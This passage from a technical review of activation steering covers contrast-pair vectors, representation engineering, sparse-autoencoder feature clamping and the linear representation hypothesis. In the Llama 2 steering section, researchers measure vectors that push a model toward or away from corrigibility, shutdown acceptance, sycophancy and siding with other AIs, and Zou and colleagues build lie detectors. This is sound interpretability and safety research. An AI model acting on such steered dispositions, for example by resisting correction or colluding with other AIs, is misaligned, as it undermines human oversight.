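The largest gains came on two versions of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions. Alpaca's combined score doubled from 32.5 to 65.1 (the abstract mislabels these figures as truthfulness), and its share of true answers rose from 32.7 to 66.6 per cent. Vicuna's share of true answers rose from 55.6 to 88.6 per cent, but its combined score rose only from 51.5 to 74.0, which implies that its share of informative answers fell from about 93 to 84 per cent. Some of Vicuna's gain in truthfulness therefore came from giving less informative answers.

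Li and colleagues then applied the same directions and settings to three other tests. Accuracy on Natural Questions, which uses real Google queries, rose from 46.6 to 51.3 per cent. It rose from 89.6 to 91.1 on trivia questions and from 35.7 to 40.2 on a test of academic knowledge. All three tests were multiple-choice, so the gains show that the model more often ranked the right answer above the wrong ones, but they are weaker evidence about what it would write.

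Li and colleagues started from a 40 per cent gap between how often probes could identify true answers and how often LLaMA-7B gave them. They took this as a sign that the model "knows" more than it says. The comparison is rough, since a probe that guesses is right half the time and a model that writes its own answer has no such baseline. The steering result is better evidence, because a direction with no usable information about truth should have done no better than the random one.

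### Contrastive Activation Addition

In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) returned to adding a vector to the residual stream at one layer, but averaged the vector over hundreds of pairs of prompts. They used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had already fine-tuned for safety.

They built their pairs in the multiple-choice format that Cao and colleagues later criticized. A question about corrigibility, the willingness to let humans correct or change an AI system, asks the model whether it consents to speaking in more slang. Answer (A) consents and answer (B) refuses. The researchers ran the model once with each letter and recorded the activation there. With N pairs, the vector is

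v = (1/N) × sum of [activation at the matching letter − activation at the opposite letter]

The matching letter is the letter of the answer that shows the behavior. Both runs use the same question, so everything before the letter cancels when one run's activations are subtracted from the other's.

They made vectors for seven behaviors, each from 290 to 1,000 pairs. Each vector took about five minutes to make on one GPU. They scaled the vectors to the same length, so that a coefficient of 1 changed the activations by the same amount for every behavior. To steer, they added the vector at every token after the user's prompt. Steering had the strongest effect at around layer 13 in the smaller model and layer 14 or 15 in the larger one.

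The table gives their results for the 7-billion-parameter model at layer 13. The multiple-choice columns show the average, over 50 new questions, of the probability of the answer that matches the behavior. The open-ended columns show GPT-4's average rating, from 0 to 10, of how strongly 50 written answers showed the behavior.

| Behavior | Choice, −1 | Choice, 0 | Choice, +1 | Written, −1 | Written, 0 | Written, +1 |
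|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siding with other AIs | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.94 |
| Corrigibility | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 2.30 | 2.82 | 4.70 |
| Hallucination | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 2.60 | 3.28 | 3.84 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 1.65 | 4.38 |
| "Survival instinct" | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 4.28 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Sycophancy | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 1.26 |
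| Refusal | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 4.60 | 4.62 | 4.62 |

Despite its name, the "survival instinct" row measures comfort with being turned off. GPT-4 was instructed to give a 10 to answers that expressed this comfort, and with the vector added, the model told a user "Please feel free to unplug me".

Corrigibility shifted substantially in the intended direction on both measures. For other behaviors the two measures often disagreed, so a multiple-choice test alone would have given the wrong idea of several of these vectors. Between −1 and +1, the refusal vector more than doubled the probability of the refusing answer but made almost no difference to what the model wrote. At +1, the vector for immediate rewards left the multiple-choice score flat but more than doubled the rating of written answers. Adding the sycophancy vector made written answers more sycophantic but lowered the probability of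 the sycophantic multiple-choice answer, from 0.69 to 0.62 in the smaller model and from 0.63 to 0.60 in the larger one, although Panickssery and colleagues say that the method consistently steered multiple-choice results for every behavior.

Larger coefficients made the written text worse, so the researchers kept to a narrow range.

They also found that a vector made at layer 13 worked at other layers, and even better at some earlier ones, but its effect dropped steeply around layer 17. By then the model may have finished using the information that the vector changes. Vectors made from the base model, which had no chat training, also steered the chat model, especially between layers 10 and 15. The refusal vector was made from activations at single letters, but what it captured also appears in normal sentences. When the researchers compared it with the model's activations on an ordinary reply,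 the similarity was positive at phrases such as "I cannot help" and negative at the description of the forbidden act.

### Why the average, and what it leaves out

Both Li and Panickssery's groups ended up with a difference in means, and it remains the usual choice. There is a simple mathematical case for it. Let d₁ to dₙ be the differences for n contrast pairs, and let d̄ be their mean. To replace all of them with one vector v, measure the total squared error:

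E(v) = ‖d₁ − v‖² + … + ‖dₙ − v‖²

Each term can be split, since dᵢ − v = (dᵢ − d̄) + (d̄ − v). Expanding the squares gives cross terms, but these add up to zero, because deviations from a mean always cancel. What remains is

E(v) = ‖d₁ − d̄‖² + … + ‖dₙ − d̄‖² + n‖d̄ − v‖²

Only the last term depends on v, and it is zero when v = d̄. The mean therefore has a smaller error than any other vector.

For example, suppose three pairs have differences (2, 0), (1, 1) and (3, −1). Their mean is (2, 0), and the squared errors are 0, 2 and 2, for a total of 4. If v is (2, 1) instead, the squared errors are 1, 1 and 5, for a total of 7. The formula also gives 7, because the squared distance between (2, 1) and the mean is 1, and 4 + 3 × 1 = 7.

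*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) includes a theorem that the mean of the differences is the optimal vector for moving negative examples toward positive ones. Averaging also reduces noise. Suppose each difference is the sum of a part that all pairs share and an accidental part that varies independently from pair to pair. Averaging over n pairs preserves the shared part and shrinks the accidental part in proportion to 1/√n, so with 400 pairs the accidental part is a twentieth of its size in a single pair. This noise reduction is the main advantage over activation addition, which uses only one pair.

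Minimizing E(v) doesn't guarantee control over the model's behavior, because E(v) doesn't include the model's output. It weights every number in the activation equally, whether or not later layers use it. If later layers ignored the first number in the example above, adding the best-fitting vector, (2, 0), would have no effect, while the worse-fitting (2, 1) might work. Similarly, in Anthropic's test with the Jacobian lens, a small part of each subtraction vector produced most of the effect.

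The mean also hides disagreement between pairs. In the example, two of the three pairs differ along the second number, but in opposite directions, so the mean shows no difference there. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026), a study of a network that generates particle-physics data, also notes that single pairs can respond strongly and still cancel out in the mean. It compares the difference in means with a criterion that also limits the spread and the average response of the examples the edit should leave alone.

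Researchers can check how much the pairwise differences disagree before they steer. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that vectors steer more reliably when these differences point in similar directions. He also proposed an index, d′, which *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) uses to help choose settings. To compute it, researchers project all the activations onto the line through the two groups' means, then divide the distance between the means by the groups' typical standard deviation. If the means are 3 apart and each group has a standard deviation of 1, d′ is 3 and the groups barely overlap. The same steering vector could have a d′ of only 1 if the standard deviation were 3, and many negative examples would then lie further along the line than many positive ones.

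### Confounds in contrast pairs

Averaging removes incidental differences that vary from pair to pair, but not a difference that most pairs share, even if it has nothing to do with the target behavior.

Answer letters are the clearest example. When Panickssery and colleagues plotted the activations behind their vectors in two dimensions, the activations always separated by whether the token was "A" or "B". They separated by behavior only from about a third of the way through the model, so a vector taken from the early layers would mostly encode the answer letter. For refusal, the separation by behavior appeared suddenly between layers 9 and 10.

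The size of the leak is easy to work out. Let a − b be the difference that the letters alone make, and suppose that A is the matching answer in a share p of the pairs. Those pairs contribute a − b, and the rest contribute its opposite, so the average contains

(2p − 1)(a − b)

If A is always the answer that matches the behavior, the vector contains the full difference between the activations for the two letters. If A matches in 70 per cent of pairs, the vector contains 40 per cent of that difference, and if A matches in half of them, it contains none. Assigning letters at random across 290 pairs would typically leave about 6 per cent, so it is safer to balance them exactly. Balancing cancels the letters' average effect, but the activation at a letter may still contain little information about the behavior.

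The answer letter probably carries the behavior for some questions but not for others. When Panickssery and colleagues let the model keep writing after each letter, it typically went on to justify the answer that letter stood for. After a sycophantic answer to a Sikh user, for instance, it wrote that it completely agreed. But in Cao and colleagues' buried-gold example, the model contradicted the letter it had been given. The format is convenient enough that *Sweep Less, Steer More* still used it in late 2026.

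The wording of the answers can also affect the vector. In the corrigibility example, the matching answer begins with "Yes" and the opposite answer with "No". One of the published hallucination questions asks whether the Marauder's Map from *Harry Potter* helped bring the United States into the First World War, and the hallucinated answer again begins with "Yes". If enough pairs follow this pattern, both vectors will contain a general push towards agreement, the same problem that may affect Cao and colleagues' combined vectors. The refusal vector, which comes from pairs that contrast refusing an improper request with complying, may have a similar problem. When the researchers added it and asked for the model's favorite planet, the model replied, "As an AI assistant, I don't have personal preferences or feelings", a disclaimer about being an AI that often accompanies a refusal but is different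 from one.

Token position causes trouble whenever the two prompts have different lengths. One of the wedding vectors in activation addition came from "I talk about weddings constantly" minus "I do not talk about weddings constantly". The sentences differ only by a negation, but the method aligns them from the left, so they differ at almost every position: the fourth word is "weddings" in one and "talk" in the other, and at the sixth position the method subtracts "weddings" from a padding space. The vector did make GPT-2-XL talk about weddings, but the contrast between the two sentences is a poor description of what the researchers added.

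Recording activations across whole responses, instead of at one letter, makes the mismatch worse, because two responses rarely have the same word in the same place. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) addresses this by pairing each activation from a positive response with the most similar one from a negative response, measured by cosine similarity, and subtracting the negative activation from the positive one. Each activation contains information about both its own token and the context. If the paired activations come from similar tokens, the subtraction largely cancels the token information and leaves the difference in context. However, closer matches may also cancel more of the target concept.

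Other researchers compute a vector at every layer and several token positions and then select one, as *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) does. This avoids guessing where the concept is clearest. But 32 layers and five positions give 160 candidates, and the one that does best on a small set of prompts may do so partly by luck. The final test therefore needs prompts that weren't used in the selection.

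A varied dataset is the usual protection against confounds, because a quirk of wording is less likely to appear in every example. But Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, argue that diverse data also introduces irrelevant features into both probe directions and differences in means, which makes steering less robust. They filter the vectors with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct activations from a small number of features. This requires a dictionary of the features in the activations, which contrast pairs alone do not provide.

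## Representation engineering and learned feature dictionaries

Turner, Li and Panickssery's groups built their vectors mainly to change what a model writes. In the same year, *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) combined steering with monitoring. Researchers first read a concept from a model's activations to monitor it, then change those activations to control it. If a direction predicts honesty but moving the activations along it doesn't make the model more or less honest, the model probably doesn't use that direction.

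Zou and colleagues also chose a different unit of analysis, patterns of activity across whole layers. Mechanistic interpretability, the main alternative, works from the bottom up and explains a network through its neurons and the circuits that connect them. Zou and colleagues argue that circuits take a great deal of manual work to find. They also argue that networks often keep working when researchers remove entire layers, which is hard to reconcile with an explanation purely in terms of circuits, though backup circuits might explain it. The practical case for their approach is stronger, because a researcher can look for honesty without first finding the neurons that produce it.

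### Linear Artificial Tomography

Zou and colleagues call their reading method Linear Artificial Tomography (LAT), by analogy with brain scans. For a concept such as truthfulness, it works as follows:

1. The researcher puts each text into a template that asks about the concept. The template for truthfulness gives a question and an answer and ends with the unfinished sentence "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is".
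2. The model runs on each text, and the researcher records the activation at the last token, just before the model would give its verdict.
3. The researcher groups the texts into pairs, usually between 5 and 128 of them, subtracts one activation from the other in each pair, and scales every difference to length 1.
4. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the differences vary most. This direction, the first principal component, is the reading vector.
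5. To read a new text, the researcher projects its activation onto the reading vector.

To study something the model does, such as lying, the researcher instead uses a template to prompt the model to play an honest or a dishonest person, and records its activations throughout the response.

When Zou and colleagues used LAT to read how pleasant a scenario was from a model's activations, accuracy dropped sharply without the template. LAT may therefore capture a judgment that the model might not make unless asked.

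Computing a difference-in-means vector requires labels, but LAT can pair texts at random. The first text is truer in some pairs and the second in others, so the differences between their activations average close to zero. These differences still spread out along the line between false and true, and PCA can find that line. PCA doesn't determine which end is true, so Zou and colleagues needed some labels to set the vector's sign. They also used labels to choose the layer.

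PCA normally subtracts the mean before it measures variation. If every pair is in the same order, such as honest minus dishonest, this would remove the difference the researcher wants. LAT avoids this by reversing the sign of every other difference.

PCA and the mean can still give different directions. Suppose four pairs have the differences (3, 1), (3, 1), (3, −1) and (3, −1). Their mean is (3, 0). After LAT reverses every other difference, they vary most along the first coordinate, so PCA finds the same direction. But if the differences are (1, 3), (1, 3), (1, −3) and (1, −3), the mean still lies along the first coordinate, while PCA finds the second. PCA goes wrong whenever something incidental, such as the topic, varies more within pairs than the concept does. Zou and colleagues report that a small fraction of their runs did much worse than average, which they attribute to the first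 component capturing superficial features of the texts.

### Four kinds of evidence

A reading vector might match a concept without having any role in the model's behavior. Zou and colleagues list four kinds of experiment that can test this:

| Evidence | Experiment | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Predict the concept from projections onto the direction | The activations carry information about the concept |
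| Manipulation | Push activations along the direction, or against it | The direction can cause the behavior to change |
| Termination | Remove the direction | The model needs the direction for the behavior |
| Recovery | Remove the concept completely, then restore only the direction | The direction is sufficient for the behavior |

Correlation is the weakest of these kinds of evidence. Using an honesty vector, the researchers could identify whether they had instructed a model to be honest or dishonest in over 90 per cent of new examples. But a lie detector built from such vectors also activated when the model was only discussing what would happen if it lied. An immorality detector activated on the words "use the gun" in harmless text. Both detectors may partly track a topic instead of an intention.

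Manipulation shows that later layers respond to a direction, but the model might rarely use that direction on ordinary inputs. A termination test, which removes the direction, can miss one that matters because the model may have the same information elsewhere. It can also give a false positive if the removal damages the model more generally.

Zou and colleagues ran the first three tests on five candidate vectors for utility, or how good a situation is for the person in it. To test correlation, they checked whether each vector could pick the better of two scenarios. To test manipulation, they cut 250 scenarios off midway, had Llama-2-13B-chat continue them with the vector added or subtracted, and used a sentiment classifier to compare the results. To test termination, they removed the direction and measured how much accuracy fell.

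The weights of a logistic regression probe gave the most accurate readings but hardly changed the text when used for steering, much as Li and colleagues found with truthfulness. A vector made from "Love" minus "Hate" worked well for reading and steering, but removing it caused no noticeable loss of accuracy. The first principal component, which LAT usually uses, did well on all three tests, but the difference in means did best overall, so even this comparison favors the difference in means when labels are available. Zou and colleagues did not run the recovery test here, so they did not show that any of these directions is sufficient.

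### Three ways to control a representation

The simplest controller is the reading vector, which works like any other fixed steering vector.

Researchers compute a new contrast vector for each input. While the model is answering a question, they also run that question with two opposing instructions, such as "Give a truthful answer" and "Give an untruthful answer", and subtract one set of activations from the other. They multiply the difference by a coefficient and add it to the activations in the original run. When editing several layers, they start with the earliest and recompute the contrast vector before editing the next, because each edit changes the activations that later layers receive. This method takes more than three times the usual computation.

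Low-Rank Representation Adaptation (LoRRA) moves that cost into training. It uses LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that learns only a small, low-rank change to the weight matrices. For each training prompt, the original model supplies a target activation:

target = h + αv(contrast) + βv(reading)

Here h is the original model's activation on the plain prompt, and α and β are coefficients. Training adjusts the new weights to reduce the distance between the adapted model's activation and the target at every token of the response. The loss depends only on activations, unlike in ordinary fine-tuning, which makes particular words more likely. For honesty, Zou and colleagues set α to 5 and β to 0, and trained for 40 to 80 steps on general instructions, with 16 examples per step. The learned change can then be merged into the model's weights, so it adds no computation when the model runs.

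### Reading and control on TruthfulQA

Zou and colleagues tested both reading and control on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, using Llama 2 Chat. Under standard scoring, the model gets a question right if it assigns the true answer a higher probability than any of the false ones. For the reading results, the researcher instead projects every candidate answer onto the reading vector and selects the one with the highest projection, ignoring the probabilities the model assigns. The control results use standard scoring after an edit.

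| Model | Standard scoring | Model rates each answer in words | LAT reading | Reading vector added | Contrast vector added | LoRRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 31.0 | 32.2 | 55.0–58.9 | 34.1 | 47.9 | 42.3 |
| 13B | 35.9 | 50.3 | 49.6–54.2 | 42.4 | 54.0 | 47.5 |
| 70B | 29.9 | 59.2 | 65.9–69.8 | – | – | – |

The figures are percentages, and the range under LAT covers three sets of texts used to make the reading vector. The 18.1-point improvement in the paper's abstract comes from controlling the 13B model with the contrast vector. The 70B model's reading accuracy of almost 70 per cent does not mean that it would choose the true answer that often.

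Zou and colleagues conclude from the gap between standard scoring and LAT that the models are often dishonest, since their answers depart from an internal concept of truth. This is a strong reading of the data, because standard scoring measures how probable an answer is as text, and people often write down common misconceptions. Asking the 70B model to rate how truthful each answer was almost doubled accuracy, closing about three quarters of the gap without any access to activations. On the 13B model, these ratings were about as accurate as the weakest LAT result. The best evidence for an internal concept of truth that a model's answers do not reflect comes from the 7B model, where the ratings barely improved accuracy and LAT improved it a lot.

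The contrast vector outperformed the reading vector by 13.8 points on the 7B model and 11.6 on the 13B. This fits Heyman and Vandeputte's later finding that an instruction's effect varies from token to token, which a fixed vector cannot reproduce. Zou and colleagues found that telling the model to be truthful did not improve its accuracy, even though the contrast vector came from such an instruction. The vector may work better than the instruction because subtracting the activations for the opposite instruction isolates the relevant change, and the coefficient can amplify it.

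LoRRA had smaller effects on longer tasks. In 30 games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that scores how ethically a model plays, LoRRA lowered the 7B model's immorality score from 100.2 to 93.5 and left its game reward almost unchanged. Training the 13B model in the opposite direction raised its score only from 96.6 to 97.6.

### Learning the directions without naming a concept

LAT can work without labels, but the researcher still has to name a concept and write a template for it. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead learn a large dictionary of directions from ordinary activations, and the researcher works out afterward what each direction represents. Wehner and colleagues count this as a branch of representation engineering because it also identifies representations and then uses them to control the model.

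The best-known example is the work of Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. They relied on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model can represent more concepts than its activations have numbers by using directions that are almost, but not exactly, perpendicular. An SAE tries to recover those directions. Its encoder computes a value for each feature i from an activation h:

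f_i = max(0, w_i·h + b_i)

The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a constant vector b plus a weighted sum of feature directions:

ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts the weights w, the directions d and the constants to minimize

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + …)

The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalizes large feature values, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. For example, an SAE that had learned the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) could describe the toy activation (2, 1) with feature values of 2 and 1, since 2 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (0.8, −0.6) = (2, 1).

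Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on activations from the middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token. The reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. In the largest SAE, about 65 per cent of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

### Clamping a feature

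To steer with a feature, Templeton and colleagues split each activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the error it leaves. They fix one feature's value at a target t in the reconstruction and add the error back unchanged. The result is

h + (t − f_i)d_i

Setting the first feature in the toy example to 4 gives (3.2, 2.6), the same as clamping the projection to 4. The two clamps agree here only because the feature directions are perpendicular and the feature values equal the projections. In a real SAE, the encoder computes the feature value f_i, which can be zero even when the activation has a nonzero projection onto d_i.

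Templeton and colleagues express t as a multiple of the feature's highest value on the training data and apply the clamp at every token. If that value is 4, a multiplier of 10 sets t to 40. The edit then adds 40d_i at tokens where the feature was inactive and 37d_i where its value was 3.

One feature in the largest SAE responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, both in photographs and in text in several languages. Setting this feature to 10 times its maximum activation made the model start describing itself as the bridge. Anthropic put a version of the model with the feature amplified online for 24 hours in May 2024. In examples from Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the model advised a user who had $10 to spend to drive across the bridge and pay the toll. Its love story was about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

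Another feature gives better evidence that the same feature can both detect a concept and control it. It responded to many kinds of errors in code, including a misspelled variable in three programming languages, but not to typos in English prose. Clamping it to 3 times its maximum activation made the model report an error in correct code. Clamping it to −5 times that maximum made the model predict the output that faulty code would have given without the bug.

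Such effects usually required feature values outside the range seen in the training data. Templeton and colleagues suspect that this is because related features normally become active together, while the edit changes only one. They mostly used values between −10 and 10 because values near 100 made the model repeat itself endlessly.

They also compared seven features with difference-in-means vectors built from a few examples. The vectors matched the features in two cases and failed to steer usefully in the other five. But the researchers had picked cases where feature steering already worked, and most of the vectors came from only one or two examples of each kind. They expect vectors made from more data might do as well or better, and think features are mainly valuable for finding concepts nobody thought to look for.

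### Why detecting a concept is not the same as steering it

Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) automates a similar approach. It compares feature values on positive and negative examples, picks the features that separate them best, and adds their directions to the activations. This selects features for how well they detect a concept, but the effect of adding a feature's direction d_i depends on how later layers respond to it, which the feature's values do not show. On two prompts, Templeton and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.12 between how active a feature was and how much removing it changed the output.

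Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured detection and steering separately. They used the logit lens to list the 20 words that each feature's direction most directly promotes. A feature's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that appear in this list. Its output score measures how much amplifying the feature on a neutral prompt increases the model's probability of producing the listed words.

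One feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B had an input score of 0.82 for the word "primary" and an output score near zero. Moderate steering had no visible effect, and strong steering produced "school school school", as if the model had just read "primary". Another feature, in layer 22, had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81 for "hair". Steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. Across 100 random features from every layer of two Gemma models, features in early layers tended to have high input scores and those in late layers high output scores. Few features had both. Early features may help the model interpret the word it has just read rather than choose what to write next.

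When Arad and colleagues kept only features with high output scores, the average number of listed words in each short passage about doubled, from 0.5 or 0.6 to between 1.1 and 1.4. Some of that gain arises because the output score and the test are both based on the same words. AxBench, which had ranked SAE steering below simpler methods, is a more independent check. On AxBench, dropping features with output scores below 0.1 raised the average for Gemma 2 9B from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20, but only from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, but they compare their results with AxBench's original scores, which were lower than their own unfiltered ones. The filtered averages also seem to leave out concepts whose features failed the test, so they may overstate how well the method works.

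Even a feature with a strong effect can do something its label does not suggest. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied a feature in Qwen3-1.7B that was most active when the model gave disclaimers about being an AI. Without steering, the model gave such disclaimers in 87.5 per cent of its answers to questions about its identity. Amplifying the feature did not make them more frequent. At a coefficient of 500, the model tended to switch to the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of these answers were fully coherent, and at 1,000 the disclaimers disappeared. A test at one coefficient would have missed this pattern. Suppressing a similar feature in Gemma 2 2B produced a cleaner switch, from disclaimers to a collective "we".

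The coefficient a feature needs also depends on its neighbors in the dictionary. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) searched for the smallest coefficient that raised a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. Crowded features, meaning those with many similar directions in the dictionary, tended to need smaller coefficients. The pattern was clearest at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, where the rank correlation between crowding and the required coefficient was −0.55. The correlation was between −0.16 and −0.27 on Llama 3.1 8B, and among the features that worked on Qwen3-8B, crowding did not predict which needed smaller coefficients. Khan and colleagues attribute the pattern to overlap between directions. If two directions have a cosine of 0.5, a push of 10 along one is also a push of 5 along the other. A feature may therefore be easy to steer with because the edit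 also pushes along similar directions, which would make it less specific. They did not measure side effects, so this remains untested.

The effect of editing a feature can depend as much on the context as on the feature chosen. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same feature in many contexts in Gemma 2 2B and compared the changes in the model's word scores. The changes rarely lined up along one direction. Features tied to stable facts, such as which country a city is in, had more orderly effects, but these usually spanned several directions. Features involved in operations such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt had scattered effects, as one would expect, since the word to copy is different each time. Such a feature can be essential to the task but useless for pushing the model towards a particular word.

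Testing features one at a time can also miss their combined effect and wrongly suggest that the model does not need them for a task. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three Qwen features associated with philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder. Suppressing any one of them left recipes and car-repair instructions intact, but suppressing all three replaced much of the content with placeholders. With all three suppressed, a strict test found placeholder text in 7 of 72 completions, compared with 6 of 2,400 when the researchers used random directions that distorted the activations by the same amount.

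Some methods now build a steering vector from many features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tests sets of 100 to 1,500 features on Gemma 2 2B. Using many features makes SAE steering more like steering with contrast pairs. Summing the directions of all the features, each weighted by the difference between that feature's mean values on positive and negative examples, would give the difference-in-means vector, apart from the SAE's reconstruction error.

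## What a successful edit shows about how a concept is encoded

Gradient descent, contrast pairs and feature dictionaries can all produce vectors that change what a model writes. Researchers often treat such a vector as evidence that the model encodes the steered concept as a direction, as the linear representation hypothesis holds. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 11 new papers that used the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025. But researchers use the term for several claims, and a successful edit supports only some of them.

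### Six claims under one name

| Claim | How to test it | Does successful steering support it? |
|---|---|---|
| A linear probe can read the concept from activations | Run the probe on new text | Not directly |
| Adding the direction makes the concept appear in the output | Steer, and compare with a random vector | Yes, for the model, layer and prompts tested |
| A longer push has a stronger effect | Try many coefficients | Only if the effect grows steadily |
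| Concepts combine by addition | Add two vectors at once | Only if both effects appear unchanged |
| No other direction has the same effect | Search for other vectors that work | No |
| Models encode all concepts this way | Look for counterexamples | No |

Lee and colleagues distinguish between whether a concept becomes linearly readable in a model's activations, which probes test, and whether the rest of the model uses it, which interventions test.

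How well a linear probe can read a concept depends on how the researcher defines that concept. Lee and colleagues give the example of a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes were right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time when classifying pieces as white or black, but 99 per cent of the time when classifying them as "my" pieces or "your" pieces. A claim about linear representation therefore needs to specify the model, the layer, the concept and the texts.

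Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, also give a mathematical reason to distinguish probes from steering vectors: the two change differently when the same activations are written in new coordinates. Suppose an activation is (3, 1), and the steering vector and the probe's weights are both (1, 1), so the probe reads 3 + 1 = 4. If we measure the first number in units half as large, the activation becomes (6, 1) and the steering vector (2, 1), but the probe's weights have to become (0.5, 1) to give the same reading. The steering vector and the weights matched only because of the original choice of units. This may help explain why Li's and Zou's groups both found probes that read a concept well but steered poorly.

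The claim about strength is hard to test from generated text, because the text can stay the same while the probabilities behind it change. In Subramani and colleagues' experiment, the review of the bland desserts did not change until the coefficient reached 1.5, but the probabilities may have shifted smoothly before then. As for addition, Cao and colleagues found that using two vectors together strengthened both traits, so the effects combined but were not independent.

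No number of successful edits can show that models encode all concepts as directions. The days of the week are one counterexample, since models arrange them in a circle, and Hewitt offers others. Braun considers this claim almost certainly false for transformers. The weaker claim that models encode some concepts as directions has plenty of support, but Lee and colleagues note that it is almost impossible to refute because any counterexample can count as an exception.

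A failed edit is also hard to interpret, because the layer may still contain the concept. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) uses one score for whether a layer contains a concept in any form and another for whether the concept lines up with the model's output. In the middle of Gemma 2 2B, all five families of facts scored above 0.7 for presence and zero for alignment. Difference-in-means steering fails in such cases.

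### A formal version for the last layer

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) showed how three ideas behind the hypothesis are related: word pairs such as king/queen and man/woman differ along a shared direction, a linear probe can detect the concept, and adding a vector can change it.

Their theory covers the final activation h and the list of weights g that the model uses to score each word. A word's score is h·g, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. For two words, this gives

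log [p(queen) / p(king)] = h·(g(queen) − g(king))

Suppose the differences for all male/female pairs are positive multiples of one direction u. Then the log odds of "queen" over "king" are a positive multiple of h·u, so u works as a probe. Adding cv to the activation changes the log odds by the same multiple of c(v·u), so at this layer the effect is exactly proportional to c.

A good steering vector should also leave other concepts unchanged. Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if they can vary independently. Gender and language are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover every combination. Changing English to French and changing English to Russian are not separable, because the same word can't be changed to both languages at once.

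To change gender without changing language, a steering vector needs a positive dot product with the direction used to read gender and a dot product of zero with the direction used to read language. Suppose these directions are (1, 0) for gender and (1, 1) for language. Steering with (1, 0) raises both readings by 1. Steering with (1, −1) raises gender by 1 and leaves language unchanged, so in this example it is a better steering direction than the one that best reads gender.

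The mismatch comes from using the ordinary dot product to judge angles. An inner product is a rule for calculating lengths and angles, and the dot product is only one such rule, which training does not favor over the others. The model's probabilities depend only on the products h·g, so doubling the first number in every g and halving the first number in every h would leave every probability the same but change the angles between the word differences.

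Park and colleagues instead choose a rule under which separable concepts are perpendicular, and call it the causal inner product. It also converts each reading direction into the matching steering direction. In the example, its matrix has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2), and turns (1, 0) into (1, −1) and (1, 1) into (0, 1). For a real model, they estimate the matrix from the covariance matrix of the weights g across the vocabulary. To do this, they assume that a randomly chosen word's gender reveals almost nothing about its language.

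They tested the theory on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 with 27 concepts. For 26 of them, the differences between paired words lined up much better than those between random pairs. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. They also added the male-to-female steering vector to the final activation for "Long live the". The most likely next word changed from "king" to "queen", and at the highest coefficient "king" dropped out of the top five. In a related test, the vector raised the odds of "queen" against "king" without changing the odds of "King" against "king".

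The perpendicular directions are less impressive than they seem, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular anyway. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that the same pattern appears "practically everywhere", including where it should not. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* extends the theory to concepts with no natural opposite, such as "is an animal", and tests it on more than 900 of them.

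The larger limitation is that the proofs cover only the last layer. They rely on the simple formula that turns the final activation into probabilities, and no such formula holds in the middle of the model, where steering usually works best. Lee and colleagues list this gap as an open problem, because experiments find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* partly explains why directions appear at all. In its simplified model of language, next-word training and gradient descent together favor linear representations and also tend to make independent concepts nearly perpendicular under the ordinary dot product.

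### Directions that both read and control

The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from directions that work both for reading a concept from the model's activations and for steering its behavior. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a "truth direction," found by Marks and Tegmark, that let a simple probe separate true statements from false ones across many topics. Zou and colleagues' truthfulness vector worked for both reading and steering, but it was much better at picking out true answers than at making the model prefer them.

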